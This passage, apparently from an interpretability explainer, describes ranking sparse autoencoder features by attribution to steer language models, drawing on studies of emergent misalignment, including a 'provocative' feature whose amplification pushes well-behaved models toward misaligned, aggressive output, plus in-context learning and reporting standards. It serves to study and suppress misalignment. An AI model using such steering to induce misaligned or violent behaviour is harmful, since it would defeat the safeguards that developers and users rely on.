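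They suppressed each feature in the misaligned model, turned it up in a well-behaved model, and had a language model grade the results. They did the same with the 100 features whose activation differed most between the two models. In both case studies, the attribution list contained more features that could shift the behaviour in either direction, and its features changed the behaviour more on average.

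The comparison does not isolate the benefit of using gradients, because the two lists differ in the kind of contrast as well as in the score. The attribution list comes from comparing good and bad completions from one model, while the activation list comes from comparing two models. A fairer test of the gradient would rank features by their activation difference between the same pairs of completions, measured on the completions' own tokens.

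The same feature came first in both attribution rankings. It also steered the well-behaved models towards the bad behaviour more strongly than any other feature on either list, increasing misalignment by 53 percent and undesirable validation by 40 percent. The texts that activate it most are long political arguments about emotionally charged issues. Steering with it produced provocative and aggressive text, often with violent rhetoric, so Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature. A label based only on the activating texts might have been "political commentary", which gives little hint of the effect of steering with it.

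The 53 and 40 percent figures show that the feature can cause these behaviours. Suppressing the feature tests more directly whether it did cause them in the misaligned models.

Sometimes the right edit is to turn a feature up rather than suppress it. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examines the features whose activation fell most after fine-tuning on bad advice. Several relate to a helpful assistant persona and promote aligned behaviour. The contrast score can detect such a feature because its baseline is the feature's average activation. If the feature is below that average and raising it would make the bad completion less likely, both factors in the formula are negative, so the score is positive even though the feature needs to be turned up.

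### When to use the gradient alone

Attribution is suited to choosing which features to suppress, while the gradient alone is suited to choosing which to add, because it also ranks inactive features.

An example from in-context learning shows why inactive features matter. Given "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", a model infers from the examples that it should write "slow". Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, looked for features that would make Gemma models do this without the examples. They started from the average activation vector at the arrows in prompts with examples, and rewrote it as a weighted sum of sparse features. They then adjusted the weights by gradient descent to improve the model's answers on prompts without examples, with a penalty that pushed unneeded weights to zero. This removed 50 to 80 percent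 of the features and kept the vector's effect. In the smaller Gemma model, they steered with the remaining features one at a time, and most helped with only one task or a group of similar tasks. Recomputing the gradient as the edit changes is also safer than predicting the effect from a single gradient, because Guo and colleagues found such predictions badly wrong for most features at their largest steps.

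Choosing features by gradient alone has drawbacks. *From Activation to Intervention* compared this method with choosing by activation times gradient in an image model, editing features of the image's patches to change one feature of the vector that summarizes the whole image. Of the 128 features with the largest gradients, 96.0 percent were inactive in the patches being edited. Compared with features chosen by activation times gradient, steering with features chosen by gradient alone had a larger effect at low strength but levelled off sooner, and with many features it changed more unrelated features of the summary. The paper's explanation is that the gradient-only edit pushes the image in directions that nothing in the image supports. Language models may behave differently, but a sensible procedure is to shortlist by gradient, then steer with each candidate at the intended strength and check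 both the target behaviour and the fluency of the text.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing's advice to use the model's own completions matters especially when contrasting two completions. If a person wrote the good completion and the model wrote the bad one, the difference in scores also reflects all the ways human prose differs from the model's, including length, vocabulary and punctuation, so the top features could concern style. Sampling both completions from the same model on the same prompt removes most of these differences.

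The method needs prompts on which the model sometimes shows the behaviour and sometimes doesn't, so researchers cannot apply it directly to a behaviour that the model shows every time. In that case, they could compare two similar prompts instead, or use a related model's completions and accept that the scores partly reflect differences between the models.

### How many features to edit

Editing more of the top features does not reliably strengthen the effect. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) steered Gemma-2-2B and Llama-2-7B with between 100 and 1,500 features on three tasks, such as changing the sentiment of a text. As the number of features grew, success typically rose quickly, then levelled off or fell. They also kept the top 50 features and drew another 50 at random from roughly the next 100. Over 32 draws, some of these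 mixed sets outperformed the top 100.

Liu and colleagues ranked features by activation statistics, such as the difference in a feature's average activation between good and bad examples, so their results don't directly test ranking by attribution. The likely cause, feature splitting, would affect attribution too, because some pieces of a split concept can rank low even though they point in a useful direction. Liu and colleagues therefore add features whose decoder directions resemble those of the top-ranked ones, giving less weight to less similar features. This helped in every combination of model, task and ranking method they tried, though the gains ranged from 0.02 to 4.5 percentage points.

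It makes sense to edit the top-ranked feature alone first, then add others one at a time or in groups with similar directions, and stop when the target behaviour no longer improves. These edits should be tested on different prompts from the ones used to produce the ranking, as Guo and colleagues did when comparing sets of features.

### What a report of a ranking should state

A list of features and scores is hard to use or reproduce without knowing how the scores were computed. For example, Kharlapenko and colleagues used the method of Marks and colleagues but changed the metric to cover every answer in a prompt of examples except the first. They did this because scoring only the last answer often gave task-relevant features large negative effects on the earlier examples. They also summed each feature's scores separately for each type of token, such as arrows and outputs.

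A trustworthy report gives at least the following:

- The metric, with the exact target token or completion and any rival, the probability the model gave the target, and whether the model wrote the text. It should also say what a positive score means.
- The baseline, including the texts behind any average. The note should say whether the scores use the encoder's activations or the encoder-free projection, and whether they use a plain gradient, integrated gradients or another correction.
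- The positions in the ranking, how the report treats the first token and any template tokens, and how it combines scores across positions and prompts.
- The dictionary: the model, layer, training method, number of features and typical number active per token, along with the score of the error term.
- The ablation check, with the real effect of each top feature beside its score, the effect of removing them together, and the effect of removing random active features. If the list is for steering, the check should include the steering strengths and a measure of fluency.

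For an invented ranking of the "Paris" example, this could fit in a short note:

This example ranks features by their estimated effect on the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome" after the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", so positive scores favour "Paris". The model, Gemma-2-2B, wrote "Paris" with probability 0.83. The features come from a layer 12 Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 features, about 80 of them active per token, and the error term was 0.4. Each score is the feature's encoder activation times the plain gradient of the metric, with a baseline of zero, and the signed scores are summed over all positions except the BOS token. Zeroing the top ten features one at a time moved the metric in the predicted direction for nine of them. The ten scores add up to 3.1, but removing all ten features together lowered the metric by 2.2. Removing ten random active features lowered it by 0.1.
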